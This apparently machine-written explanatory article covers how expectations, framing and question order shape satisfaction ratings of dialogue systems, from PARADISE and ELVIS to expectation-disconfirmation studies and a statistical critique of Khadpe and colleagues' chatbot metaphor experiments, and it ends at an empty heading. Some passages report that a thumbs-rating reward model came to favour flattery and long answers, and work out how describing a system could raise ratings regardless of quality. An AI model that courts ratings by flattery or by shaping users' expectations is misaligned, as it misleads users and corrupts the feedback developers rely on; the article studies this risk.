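# How expectations, framing and order change users' satisfaction ratings of dialogue systems

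## How is a conversation rated, and how does the rating become a reward?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or text. Examples include ChatGPT and telephone lines that book train seats by asking for a date and a destination. A simple way for developers to find out whether a conversation went well is to ask the user. The user's answer, either a single score or the sum of several, is a satisfaction rating. Developers use these ratings to compare systems and, since the late 1990s, to train them to favour whatever earned high scores in the past.

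In both uses, the rating serves as a measurement of the conversation, but expectations, framing and order can also affect it. An expectation is what the user believes, before or during the conversation, about how well the system will do. A traveller who expects a dreadful hotel may be pleased with an ordinary room. Framing is the description, label or instruction that presents a system or a rating task to people. For example, a yoghurt maker can call the same yoghurt "95% fat free" or "5% fat". An order effect is a change in a rating caused by position in a sequence, just as tea tastes less sweet straight after cake.

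### What users are asked

Most questionnaires consist of Likert items, which are statements that people respond to on a graded scale, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers turn these answers into numbers. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for supervising several AI coding agents at once, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the setup was easy to use and that they would want to work that way again. Researchers often add up the scores from several items because the answer to any single item is erratic.

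A well-documented questionnaire comes from the Communicator programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2000, recruited callers made trial bookings by phone with nine automated travel-planning systems. After each call, Walker, Aberdeen and colleagues (2001), in *DARPA communicator dialog travel planning systems*, had the caller grade five statements from 1 to 5:

- Task ease: it was easy to get the information I wanted.
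- Speech quality: the system was easy to understand.
- User expertise: I knew what I could say or do at each point.
- Expected behaviour: the system worked the way I expected it to.
- Future use: I would like to use this system regularly.

The sum, from 5 to 25, was the satisfaction rating.

One of the five statements is about expected behaviour, so the score partly measures expectation. That statement is worth as many points as the one about ease of use, and two callers who answer the other four identically can still differ by four points.

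It is less clear what these callers meant. Taken literally, "worked the way I expected" means that the system matched the caller's expectations, so somebody who expected a useless system and got one should agree strongly. A caller may also read it more loosely, as something like "worked properly", but would still be judging the system by a standard they held before the call.

Some newer scales treat expectation differently. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) rates conversations between programmers and language models on a five-point satisfaction scale, and reserves the top score for an experience "that exceeds expectations". On a literal reading of the Communicator statement, a system that exceeded its user's expectations would lose points. A language model assigned the scores in the 2025 paper, and human reviewers agreed with it in over 87% of cases.

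### Predicting satisfaction: the PARADISE framework

A developer who has only a rating cannot tell what to fix. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to trace satisfaction back to things that a researcher can count. (The name abbreviates "paradigm for dialogue system evaluation".) The framework assumes that a dialogue system should above all satisfy its users, and that satisfaction depends on whether the user got the task done and on what the conversation cost in time and trouble. The formula is

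Performance = α · N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) stands for task success. The researcher lists the facts that user and system must exchange, which for a train enquiry might be the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the exact time. P(A) is the proportion of these facts that were exchanged correctly, and P(E) is the proportion that would have been correct by chance. Then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on clearing up misunderstandings. The function N puts these quantities on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. α and the wᵢ are weights, and Σ adds up the weighted costs. Researchers estimate the weights from satisfaction ratings, using linear regression to find the values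 with which the formula best predicts those ratings.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data about two train-timetable systems. System A checks what it has heard with explicit yes-or-no questions. System B slips the check into its next question, which is quicker but lets more errors through. A gets 79.5% of the facts right (κ = 0.777) and B only 59% (κ = 0.555). In a made-up sample of sixteen users, eight for each system, A's average rating is 2 and B's is 3.5, and the regression gives

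Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repair utterances)

B scores higher, at 0.44 against −0.44, although with so few users the difference is not statistically significant. The less accurate system wins because these imaginary users minded repairs about twice as much as failure. The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence about real users, but they show that the weights reflect what raters reward, which may not be what serves them best.

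With real callers the predictions are much less accurate. In *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues fitted the formula to the calls from 2000 and found weights of 0.43 for task completion, 0.21 for speech recognition accuracy, −0.15 for task duration and 0.14 for the length of the system's turns. Together these accounted for 38% of the variance in satisfaction, and a similar model for a second round in 2001 accounted for 27%. The unexplained variance will include noise and differences in how generously people rate. It may also include the effect of expectations, which the formula has no term for.

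PARADISE now serves mostly as a baseline for newer methods, according to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), but some researchers still fit it. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (2026), Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues had programmers ask a coding assistant whether a medical-records program met privacy and security requirements drawn from US health law. The programmers' agreement with the assistant's verdicts averaged 3.27 out of 4, but the verdicts scored only 0.381 against expert judgement on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. When the researchers fitted the PARADISE formula, long answers lowered satisfaction, initiative by the assistant raised it, and task success dropped out of the model. The exact weights are not very reliable, because the regression began with 21 candidate predictors and only 32 conversations,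 but the gap between agreement and accuracy does not depend on that regression. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against optimising a system for the fitted function because they expect this would only make its wrong answers more convincing.

### From rating to reward

PARADISE nevertheless soon made it possible to optimise a system for such a function. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2011) describes an early case, with initial results from 1997. The system, ELVIS, read people their email over the phone. It had a choice of actions at several points in a call. It could lead the caller through a menu or wait for a request, and when several messages matched a request, it could read out the first one or ask the caller to narrow the choice. A policy is the rule, usually learned, by which a dialogue system chooses what to say next. Even this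 small system had 1,062,882 possible policies.

Walker had 73 people make three calls each while ELVIS picked among its options at random. After each call they filled in a satisfaction survey, which again included a question on whether ELVIS had worked the way they expected. Walker fitted a PARADISE formula to these 219 calls and used its output for each call as the reward, the number that training is meant to maximise. The fitted weights were 0.54 for how well ELVIS recognised speech, 0.27 for whether callers thought they had finished the task, −0.09 for how often they interrupted, and 0.15 for how often ELVIS rejected what it had heard and said it had not understood. The last weight is positive, so a higher rate of rejections raises a call's reward if everything else is equal. This need not mean that callers liked rejections, because Walker calculated the recognition score partly from them.

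The reward arrives only at the end of a call, and training has to divide the credit among the choices that led there. It does so by working backwards. The last choice in a call is worth the average reward of the calls in which the system made it. A choice one step earlier is worth the average value of the situations that follow from it, on the assumption that the system chooses as well as possible from then on. The calculation continues in this way back to the opening line. In symbols, the value U of taking action a in situation s is

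U(a, s) = R(a, s) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ U(a′, s′)

where R is any reward paid on the spot (zero in ELVIS until the call ended), P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the value of the best action available there. The trained policy takes the most valuable action in every situation. Why a caller was pleased plays no part in the calculation.

The policy that Walker obtained led callers through the menu and read the first matching message immediately. Six new users tried it in three calls each, and their satisfaction averaged 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, against 27.5 during training. The improvement in satisfaction was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047) and rests on six people. Their calls were also longer, at 369 seconds against 312. Walker also notes that the choice of reward mattered a great deal. Callers could complete the tasks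 with any version of ELVIS, so a reward for task completion would have shown no difference between the strategies.

Walker and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that once the weights are known, a developer can use the formula to predict ratings instead of collecting them. Language models are trained in a similar way. A reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements, replaces the formula, and the policy is the language model itself.

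Judgements come in several forms. In a pairwise vote, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Users of finished products more often get thumbs up and down buttons. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found feedback forms in 32 of them, most commonly thumbs up and down, often followed by a list of preset reasons or a text box. They also showed eBay users alternatives, but most preferred the thumbs and found a five-star scale too finely graded and unclear in scope. These users disagreed, however, about whether clicking a thumb rated the latest output or the feature as a whole.

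Some developers use such clicks in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples to predict whether a user would give a response a "Love" reaction. This model was combined with one for safety and one for helpfulness, which was trained on pairwise votes by expert annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in public use, explains why its developers did not use predicted thumbs ratings directly as a reward. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-nights are common, and seldom rewarded an early clarifying question, so the predictor came to favour flattery and long answers. The developers kept it as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

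### How experiments separate the influences

To learn whether an expectation or a label changes ratings, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the conversation the same. One way to control the conversation is a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the system. Walker began the design of ELVIS with such a study, but to find out what callers would ask for. The experimenter must also decide which conditions each participant sees.

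In a between-subjects design, each person experiences only one condition, as the sixteen imaginary users of the train systems did, so exposure to another condition can't affect their rating. But some people give high marks to everything, and the experimenter needs many participants for such differences to average out.

In a within-subjects design, each person tries several conditions in turn. This lets researchers compare ratings from the same person, so they need fewer participants. The drawback is carry-over, the influence of one system on the rating of the next. Experimenters guard against it by counterbalancing, which means giving different people different orders so that each system appears equally often in each position. In the Communicator study of 2000, every caller phoned all nine systems, and *2000 Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Aberdeen and Sanders, 2002) reports that the order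 was counterbalanced. Counterbalancing keeps the comparison of average ratings fair as long as every system affects the next one's rating to about the same degree. It does not remove carry-over from the individual ratings, which are what a policy trains on.

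## Why would expectations change the rating of the same conversation?

Suppose two callers book the same train through the same automated line and hear the same words, but one expected a clever assistant and the other a clumsy one. Researchers disagree about which caller will give the higher rating. Most of their evidence comes from marketing, where experimenters since the 1960s have led people to expect a good or a poor product, let them try it, and asked how satisfied they were.

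### Assimilation, contrast and disconfirmation

People may shift their ratings towards what they expected, which is called assimilation. The caller who expected a clever assistant would then be more satisfied. *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* (Schiebler, 2019) reviews 325 studies of expectations and satisfaction and discusses two explanations for assimilation.

The more popular explanation is dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when they learn something that counts against a choice they have made. A disappointed buyer can relieve this discomfort by deciding that the product is not so bad. Schiebler points out that this covers only disappointments. A buyer whose product turns out better than expected has no such discomfort to relieve, so the theory does not explain why low expectations would make that buyer less pleased with it.

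The other explanation is that people treat an expectation as a hypothesis and mostly notice evidence in its favour. A caller who expects a clumsy system notices misheard station names that a caller who expects a clever one would overlook. This explanation implies that assimilation should be strongest when an experience is hard to judge, and Schiebler cites two studies that found this.

Contrast shifts ratings the opposite way, away from the expectation, so the caller who expected a clumsy system would be the happier of the two. The usual explanation is that people judge an experience by how far it departs from what they are used to, much as lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand. Surprise may then exaggerate the difference. Schiebler describes an early experiment by Cardozo (1965) in which people with high expectations of a pen rated it lower than people with low expectations did, but only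 if they had made little effort to get it. When they had made more effort, the pattern reversed. Dissonance theory can explain the reversal, because people find it more uncomfortable to admit that a pen is poor when they have worked for it.

On a combined view, people assimilate small gaps between expectation and performance and contrast large ones. Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, tested this against pure assimilation, pure contrast and "generalized negativity", the idea that any mismatch is unpleasant, even a favourable one. The results supported the combined view. When expectations were far above what the product delivered, people could rate it lower than when expectations were somewhat less inflated. If so, exaggerating a product's quality helps its ratings only when the exaggeration is small.

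Most later studies use the model that Oliver (1980) proposed in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*. In this model, a person's expectation sets a starting level of satisfaction. Satisfaction then moves up or down with disconfirmation, which is the difference between how well something seemed to do and how well the person expected it to do. Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of a flu vaccination, with people who had the injection and people who did not. Under the model, a higher expectation has two opposite effects, because it raises the starting level but makes it harder for the product to do better than expected. *When Do Customers Get What They Expect?*, a later paper on service customers, accordingly calls the role of expectations ambivalent.

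### What can be estimated

A simple equation shows how the two effects combine. Let S be the satisfaction rating, P the performance that the user perceived and E the expectation, all on a scale from 1 to 7. Then

S = b0 + bP·P + bE·E + bD·(P − E)

The b's are weights, like those in the PARADISE formula. bE is the pull of the expectation itself, which is assimilation. bD is the effect of disconfirmation, which produces contrast because E enters disconfirmation with a minus sign. bP is included because good performance may please people whatever they expected. The model needs this term because Tse and Wilton (1988), in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, found in a laboratory experiment that perceived performance affected satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectation and disconfirmation. Without it, the model can become trivial. Schiebler notes that if satisfaction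 is simply expectation plus disconfirmation, and disconfirmation is performance minus expectation, expectation cancels out and satisfaction equals perceived performance.

Multiplying out the bracket and collecting terms gives

S = b0 + (bP + bD)·P + (bE − bD)·E

The equation now has two slopes, one for P and one for E, but three unknown weights, so no amount of data on S, P and E can separate them. Suppose one population has bP = 0.5, bE = 0.1 and bD = 0.3, and another has bP = 0.1, bE = 0.5 and bD = 0.7. In both, the slope for performance is 0.8 and the slope for expectation is −0.2, so the two populations give identical ratings in every situation, although assimilation is five times as strong in the second. Researchers can estimate only the net effect of expectation, bE − bD.

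For anyone who just wants higher ratings, and for a policy trained on ratings, only the net effect of expectations on ratings matters. If it is positive, raising expectations raises the rating of the same perceived performance, and if it is negative, lowering expectations does.

The first two columns of ratings below show one example of each sign. Both use b0 = 1, bP = 0.3 and a conversation the user perceives as a 5.

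| Expectation | Assimilation stronger (bE = 0.5, bD = 0.3) | Contrast stronger (bE = 0.1, bD = 0.3) | Shortfalls weigh more (bE = 0.3, surplus 0.1, shortfall 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

With the stronger assimilation, a user who expected a 6 rates the conversation 5.2, and one who expected a 3 rates it 4.6. With the stronger contrast, raising the expectation from 3 to 6 lowers the rating by 0.6 points instead of raising it by 0.6. In both cases the rating changes linearly with expectation, so the expectation that produces the highest rating is at one end of the scale.

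The last column drops the assumption that a shortfall matters exactly as much as a surplus of the same size. Prospect theory, an influential account of decisions in economics, holds that losses weigh more than equal gains, and people may well treat a broken promise as a loss. The disconfirmation term then splits in two:

S = b0 + bP·P + bE·E + bG·max(P − E, 0) − bL·max(E − P, 0)

Here max(P − E, 0) is the surplus, if any, and max(E − P, 0) is the shortfall. While the user expects less than they get, each extra point of expectation changes the rating by bE − bG, which is +0.2 in the example. Once they expect more than they get, each extra point changes it by bE − bL, or −0.3. The rating is therefore highest when the user expects exactly what they get, so in this example it is best to describe the system accurately. This holds only if bE lies between bG and bL. If assimilation (bE) is stronger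 than the shortfall penalty (bL), overselling the system raises the rating, and if it is weaker than the surplus bonus (bG), underselling does.

A system usually has one description for many conversations, some better than others. The average rating is then highest when a share (bE − bG)/(bL − bG) of the conversations falls short of the expectation. With these weights, the description that maximizes the average rating would disappoint 40% of users.

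Separating surplus from shortfall makes it possible to estimate how much more a shortfall weighs than a surplus, from the bend in the line, but the four coefficients still can't be estimated separately. Adding the same amount to bE, bG and bL and subtracting it from bP leaves every predicted rating unchanged.

Researchers need a more flexible equation to detect bends. Polynomial regression adds the squares of performance and expectations, and their product, so that the fitted surface can curve. Schiebler knew of only five studies of expectations and satisfaction that had used it. Three found curved surfaces, including Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal (2011), which followed 1,113 users of information-sharing software. It found both the combined pattern of assimilation and contrast and a larger effect of shortfalls than of surpluses. The other two studies found that only performance mattered. One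 was Schiebler's own experiment, which varied both the quality of a drugstore product and what 269 people expected of it. If shortfalls affect satisfaction more than surpluses do, accurate expectations can be best, whereas on Anderson's combined view mildly exaggerated expectations still raise satisfaction somewhat.

### Asking people whether their expectations were met

Oliver avoided the estimation problem by asking users about disconfirmation directly instead of calculating it. Users rate on a scale how much worse or better something was than they had expected. Because this rating is its own measurement, a regression can estimate a separate weight for it.

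Schiebler is sceptical because, after using a product, people can compare it only with their memory of what they expected, and the experience may have altered that memory. The question may also prompt a comparison they would not otherwise have made.

Past studies support these doubts. Schiebler pooled data from 130 publications and calculated average correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Expectation and perceived performance correlated at 0.34. If people calculated disconfirmation by subtracting expectation from perceived performance, and both varied equally, disconfirmation would correlate with expectation at about −0.57, because higher expectations are harder to exceed. The actual average was +0.12. Disconfirmation correlated with satisfaction at 0.60, and more strongly when people reported disconfirmation directly than when researchers calculated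 it. "Better than I expected" seems to be largely another way of saying "I liked it". The same may be true of the Communicator survey's statement that the system worked the way the caller expected.

Schiebler's averages also allow a rough estimate of the net effect. Satisfaction correlated at 0.65 with perceived performance and at 0.29 with expectation. The standard formula for a regression with two predictors then gives expectation a weight of

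(0.29 − 0.65 × 0.34) / (1 − 0.34²) ≈ 0.08

and perceived performance a weight of 0.62, both in standard deviations. Among people who perceived the same performance, those with higher expectations were therefore only very slightly more satisfied. The three averages come from partly different sets of studies, so the 0.08 could easily be a little above or below the truth. It is also compatible with strong assimilation and strong contrast that nearly cancel out.

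The correlation of 0.29 is much larger than 0.08 because people who expected more also tended to perceive better performance. In surveys, this may only mean that good products have good reputations. The average correlation between expectations and satisfaction was 0.40 in surveys that asked about expectations after use, 0.27 in surveys that asked beforehand, and 0.18 in experiments. Experiments are the best guide to cause and effect because the experimenter decides who expects what, although some of the experiments in that average varied only performance.

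Results vary widely around that average. Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck (2025), in *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction*, later extended the analysis to 184 samples, and their appendix, *Quantification and Moderator Analysis of Different Types of Disconfirmation Scales*, lists the results by study. In two product experiments by Ross and Kraft (1983), each with 160 people, expectation and satisfaction correlated negatively, at −0.16 and −0.22. In three samples of about 60 people who judged a service, Choi and Mattila (2008) found positive correlations of 0.29 to 0.39. The difference between products and services may not be chance, since the 2019 analysis also found a higher average for services (0.33) than for products (0.23). Schiebler had predicted this, reasoning that services are harder to judge. A conversation with a dialogue system is more like a service, which is some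 reason to expect assimilation, but none of these studies had people rate the same conversation under different expectations.

### A phone and a game

Raita and Oulasvirta (2011) had 36 people test a mobile phone that was new to them. Some first read a positive review of the phone, some a negative one and some none. They then did either easy or hard tasks and rated the phone's usability on a standard questionnaire. According to Aalto University's summary, *People more likely to enjoy new phone if expectations favorable, study finds* (2010), those who had read the positive review gave ratings 74% higher than the others, even when they had great trouble using the phone.

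This is clear assimilation, even on the hard tasks. High hopes followed by a frustrating half-hour should create a large gap between expectation and experience, and the combined view predicts contrast for large gaps. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because there were six combinations of review and task, with only about six people in each. Percentages also describe questionnaire scores poorly, because they depend on where the scale starts. A rise from 2 to 3.5 is an increase of 75%, but if the scale started at 0 instead of 1, the same rise would be from 1 to 2.5, or 150%.

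Michalco, Simonsen and Hornbæk (2015) obtained a more mixed result with a simple online game. In two experiments, people recruited online read either a neutral review or one designed to create an expectation, then played the game and rated it. Ratings moved towards the expectation when the game matched it, and away from it when the game's quality was inconsistent with what players expected. In the inconsistent case, ratings also correlated with the degree of disconfirmation. That correlation is weaker evidence for contrast than it may appear, because players who perceive a better game will report both a higher rating and a more favourable disconfirmation, even if their expectations have no effect. Comparing ratings between groups who read different reviews of the same game avoids this problem.

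The experiments disagree about what happens when people are promised a good product and get a disappointing one. Overselling still raised ratings in the phone experiment but lowered them in the game experiment. This may be because a simple game is easy to judge, while a person who fails a task on an unfamiliar phone can blame the phone, the task or themselves. A favourable review might make them less likely to blame the phone. That would fit the finding that ambiguity strengthens assimilation, but it is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in their participants, setting and questionnaires.

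Some expectations may be too weak to affect ratings. In *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability*, Thielsch and colleagues (2015) showed 57 students screenshots of ten websites for between a twentieth of a second and ten seconds, and asked how usable the sites would be. The students later carried out tasks on the real sites and rated them again, and the two ratings were not significantly related. The early ratings mostly reflected how attractive the students found the pages. Nobody had tried to change what the students expected, so the study did not test the effect of a review or a label. But it does suggest that a guess from a brief look affects later ratings less than an expectation people have been given reasons for. Schiebler cites a similar proposal, that people assimilate more towards expectations they hold with confidence.

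### The experience or only the answer?

The equation so far treats perceived performance as given, but expectations can change that too. A caller who expects a clever assistant may really find the conversation smoother. Or the conversation may feel the same whatever the caller expects, and the expectation may only affect the rating they choose at the end.

This matters for whether raising expectations pays. Suppose that perceived performance is P = Q + k·E, where Q is the part that depends on the system and k is how strongly expectation colours perception. Putting this into the equation for S gives a total effect of expectation of

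(bE − bD) + k·(bP + bD)

With the contrast weights from the table, the first part is −0.2. If k is 0.5, the second part is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the total is +0.1. Users would then give higher ratings after a flattering description, even though contrast outweighs assimilation at any given level of perceived performance. An experiment that only compares the ratings of two groups, as Raita and Oulasvirta's did, measures this total and cannot separate its two parts.

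If the description made the conversation more enjoyable, the higher rating fairly reflects how the user felt, even though the system booked the same ticket. If the description changed only the user's answer to the rating question, the user did not benefit from it.

Some evidence suggests that expectations affect perception. Schiebler mentions two early experiments, Anderson's and one by Olshavsky and Miller (1972), in which expectations shifted people's ratings of a product's performance as well as their satisfaction. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, studied what they call the phantom perception of adaptive artificial intelligence, and argue that the information players receive before a game shapes their experience of it. But researchers measure perceived performance by asking people about it, and people who want to seem consistent, or who defer to a reviewer,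 can adjust both their performance and satisfaction ratings without having experienced anything different.

A better test is to change when people receive the information. If they hear only after the conversation that a system is excellent, this cannot have affected the conversation itself, so any change in their ratings must come from how they remember it or how they answer. Research on public services hints at such an effect. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu (2017) ran three experiments to replicate *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*. According to a record of replications kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, the first two reproduced the original findings, but the third indicated that people used cues about what to expect as an anchor for judging performance they had already experienced. Expectations may therefore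 affect ratings at least partly without changing the experience.

A full test with a dialogue system would have three groups hold the same conversation. One group would read a description of the system beforehand, such as one of the metaphors Khadpe and colleagues used to introduce a chatbot. The second would read it after the conversation, just before giving the rating, and the third would not read it. If the description shifted ratings equally in both groups that read it, the simplest conclusion would be that it affects how people remember the conversation or how they choose a rating. If it shifted ratings only when people read it beforehand, it would have to act during the conversation.

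People who expect a clever system may ask it harder questions, so the experimenter would need a Wizard of Oz study or a fixed script to keep the conversations comparable. Objective measures would also help. Thielsch and colleagues recorded whether people completed their tasks and how long they took, and an experimenter could also measure how long users keep talking when they are free to stop. If a flattering description raised ratings and also kept people talking longer, it would be harder to argue that it had changed only the ratings.

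## Does what users are told beforehand change their ratings?

In the mid-2000s, Jokinen and Hurtig tested MUMS, a public-transport route planner for Helsinki that ran on a handheld computer. Users could speak to it or mark places on its map with a pen, and it answered with speech and graphics. *User expectations and real experience on a multimodal interactive system* (Jokinen and Hurtig, 2006) compared what test users expected with what they experienced. *Usability in Location-Based Services* (Jokinen, 2007) then discussed how the information users received beforehand affected their answers.

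All 17 users did the same tasks with the same system, MUMS. One group was told that it was a speech interface that also accepted touch, and the other that it was a touch interface that could also hold a spoken dialogue. After a 15-minute introduction, both groups filled in a questionnaire about how well they expected the system to perform. After the tasks, they filled in the same questionnaire about how well it had performed.

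The speech group complained more that the system was slow, although it responded just as quickly to speech as to taps. The touch group was happier with the system's overall performance, particularly with how often it interpreted their input correctly, although speech recognition worked about equally well for both groups. The speech group, however, found the map pleasant and intuitive, while the touch group thought less of it than they had expected to. Each group was harder on the feature that its description had put first, which looks like a contrast effect. Jokinen's explanation is that people who believe they are using a speech system expect it to converse as quickly and fluently as a person.

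With only 17 participants, the results are only suggestive. If the groups had eight and nine members, the difference between them would have to be about one and a half standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That would be a very large effect for a change of wording. The questionnaire also covered six areas, so a few differences would be likely to arise by chance. Jokinen reports the direction of the differences but not the averages. The touch group was more willing to use a system controlled by speech alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

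### Toddlers and trained professionals

A larger experiment also found contrast. For *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) recruited people online to plan a holiday with a chatbot. Participants compared trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin and Paris, then chose a hotel and flights. Before the chat, most read a sentence saying the bot was "modeled after" a certain kind of person.

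Other people had already rated, from 1 to 5, how competent and how warm a bot with each of the four metaphors would be. They rated the "trained professional travel assistant" as competent and warm, the "shrewd travel executive" as competent and cold, the "toddler" as incompetent and warm, and the "inexperienced teenager" as incompetent and fairly cold. A fifth group of participants, the control group, read no metaphor.

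The bot was actually one of five customer-support workers, which makes this a Wizard of Oz study. The workers did not know which metaphor a participant had read, and each worked with participants from every group. They kept an emotionally neutral tone, used ready-made replies for common exchanges and looked up hotels and flights in a fixed database. When asked about anything else, they said they did not have that information. Khadpe and colleagues excluded 13 participants who suspected they were talking to a human, which left 140.

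Participants rated the bot's usability before and after the chat by responding to four statements, such as that it would be (or was) easy to use or that it would be (or was) frustrating. Afterwards they also said how willing they were to keep using it and how likely they were to cooperate with it or help it. Khadpe and colleagues did not ask whether the bot had met expectations, to avoid prompting the comparison. The table gives averages on scales from 1 to 5. The last row comes from a separate study in which 80 other people read a metaphor but never used the bot.

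| Measure | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Interest in trying the bot, without having used it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People who expected less gave higher ratings after the chat. They rated usability, the measure closest to a satisfaction rating, 0.44 points higher, or about half a standard deviation. If the metaphors affected ratings only through expected usability, each extra point of expectation lowered the rating by about 0.44 / 0.69 ≈ 0.64 points. This total effect includes any effect of expectation on how people perceived the chat. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to somewhat over 1 point.

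Khadpe and colleagues explain the result by saying that users are less forgiving of mistakes when they expect a competent system, but their own averages do not fit this well. Even the users who had read a high-competence metaphor rated the bot's usability higher afterwards (3.58) than they had expected (3.10). On this measure, the bot exceeded both groups' expectations on average, and by more in the group that expected less. In the model with separate weights for surpluses and shortfalls, this suggests that assimilation was weaker than the bonus for a surplus, in which case underselling a system raises its ratings. The experiment provides little evidence about shortfalls, because on average neither group experienced one.

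The study was also a better test of modest descriptions than of boastful ones. Participants who read no metaphor expected a usability of 2.99, almost as high as those who read a high-competence one. Calling the bot a professional or an executive barely raised expectations, while calling it a toddler or a teenager clearly lowered them. The study provides evidence that lowering expectations can improve ratings, but not that raising them above their usual level harms ratings.

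### Does more modesty help more?

In a second study, Khadpe and colleagues used five metaphors of increasing competence: toddler, middle schooler, young student, recent graduate and trained professional. All five seemed warm to the raters. About 20 people chatted with the bot under each metaphor, and a control group chatted with it without one. Afterwards, the control group chose the metaphor that best suited the bot, and on average placed it at roughly the level of a recent graduate.

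Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. Most of the drop is between the toddler and the young student, although Khadpe and colleagues describe a steady decline as expected competence rises. Between the young student and the professional, expected competence rises by 1.3 points while intention to adopt falls by only 0.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The toddler differed significantly from these three metaphors, and no other pair differed significantly.

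The desire to cooperate was highest for the toddler, at 4.50, followed by 3.95 for the recent graduate, 3.87 for the professional, 3.82 for the young student and 3.52 for the middle schooler. If people simply reward a bot for exceeding their expectations, the middle schooler should have come second, not last. Perhaps only a very large surprise makes a difference, or the toddler metaphor may work for another reason, such as people finding it funny or being used to helping toddlers.

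This matters for the main result because, of the people who read a low-competence metaphor in the first study, half read about a toddler (a warm metaphor) and half about a teenager (a cold one). There was no sign that competence mattered more for warm metaphors than for cold ones, which is some evidence that the toddler did not produce the whole effect. But with about 28 people per metaphor, the test could easily have missed such a difference.

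### Checking the statistics

Khadpe and colleagues' paper contains several statistical errors, including one in the power analysis they use to justify their sample size. A power analysis calculates how many people a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. They measure effect size by f, the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of individuals within a group. They state that 25 people in each of five groups give an 80% chance of detecting an f of 0.05, but this would take almost a thousand people per group. A study with five groups of 25 can reliably detect only an f of about 0.3 or larger.

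This error does not undermine the main result. The reported effect of competence corresponds to an f of about 0.25 for usability, 0.37 for intention to adopt and 0.48 for the desire to cooperate, so a study of this size had a reasonable chance of detecting all three. The averages and standard deviations also roughly reproduce the test results for these measures. However, the true effects may well be smaller. Small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because underestimates often fail to reach significance.

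The third study, which measured interest in trying the bot, contains an error that changes a conclusion. Khadpe and colleagues report an interaction between competence and warmth, meaning that the two together attracted people more than their separate effects would suggest, with F(1,100) = 1.54 and p = 0.021. The F statistic compares the variation that an effect explains with the variation left over, and an F of 1.54 corresponds to p ≈ 0.22, which is far from significant. The 100 is also wrong, since 80 people in four groups would give 76. Competence itself changed interest by 1.45 points on a five-point scale, an effect too large for these mistakes to explain.

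The second study's main test has a similar problem. The reported F(4,114) implies 119 people, but the five groups had about 100 in total. With about 100 people, the same F of 3.70 would still be significant at p ≈ 0.01.

### Does warmth work differently?

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that warmth works the opposite way to competence, with ratings moving toward the description (assimilation), but the evidence is weaker. People who had read a warm metaphor were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85). The paper gives p < 0.01 for this difference, but the reported F of 5.96 corresponds to about 0.016. Warm metaphors had no significant effect on usability, intention to adopt, or how warm the bot seemed after the chat (3.64 against 3.50). Assimilation should be easiest to see in that last measure.

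Warm metaphors led to longer conversations, which averaged 101 words against 82 and lasted about four minutes more. Khadpe and colleagues noticed that participants in these groups tended to ask more questions and explore what the bot could do. The types of words people used did not differ significantly between the groups, but a more talkative user gives the operator more chances both to be helpful and to apologise for missing information.

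The paper also compares its results with how real chatbots fared. Fifty people rated the public descriptions of five of them. They rated Microsoft's Tay, which was described as having "zero chill", as competent but cold, and Microsoft's more successful Xiaoice as warm. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 16 hours because it attracted trolls. The comparison fits the idea that warmth encourages cooperation, but not the idea that claims of competence put people off, since Woebot and Replika were rated about as competent as Tay and did well. It is weak evidence about either idea because the five chatbots differed in many other ways, and Khadpe and colleagues warn against attributing the outcomes to the descriptions alone.

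### Have later studies repeated the result?

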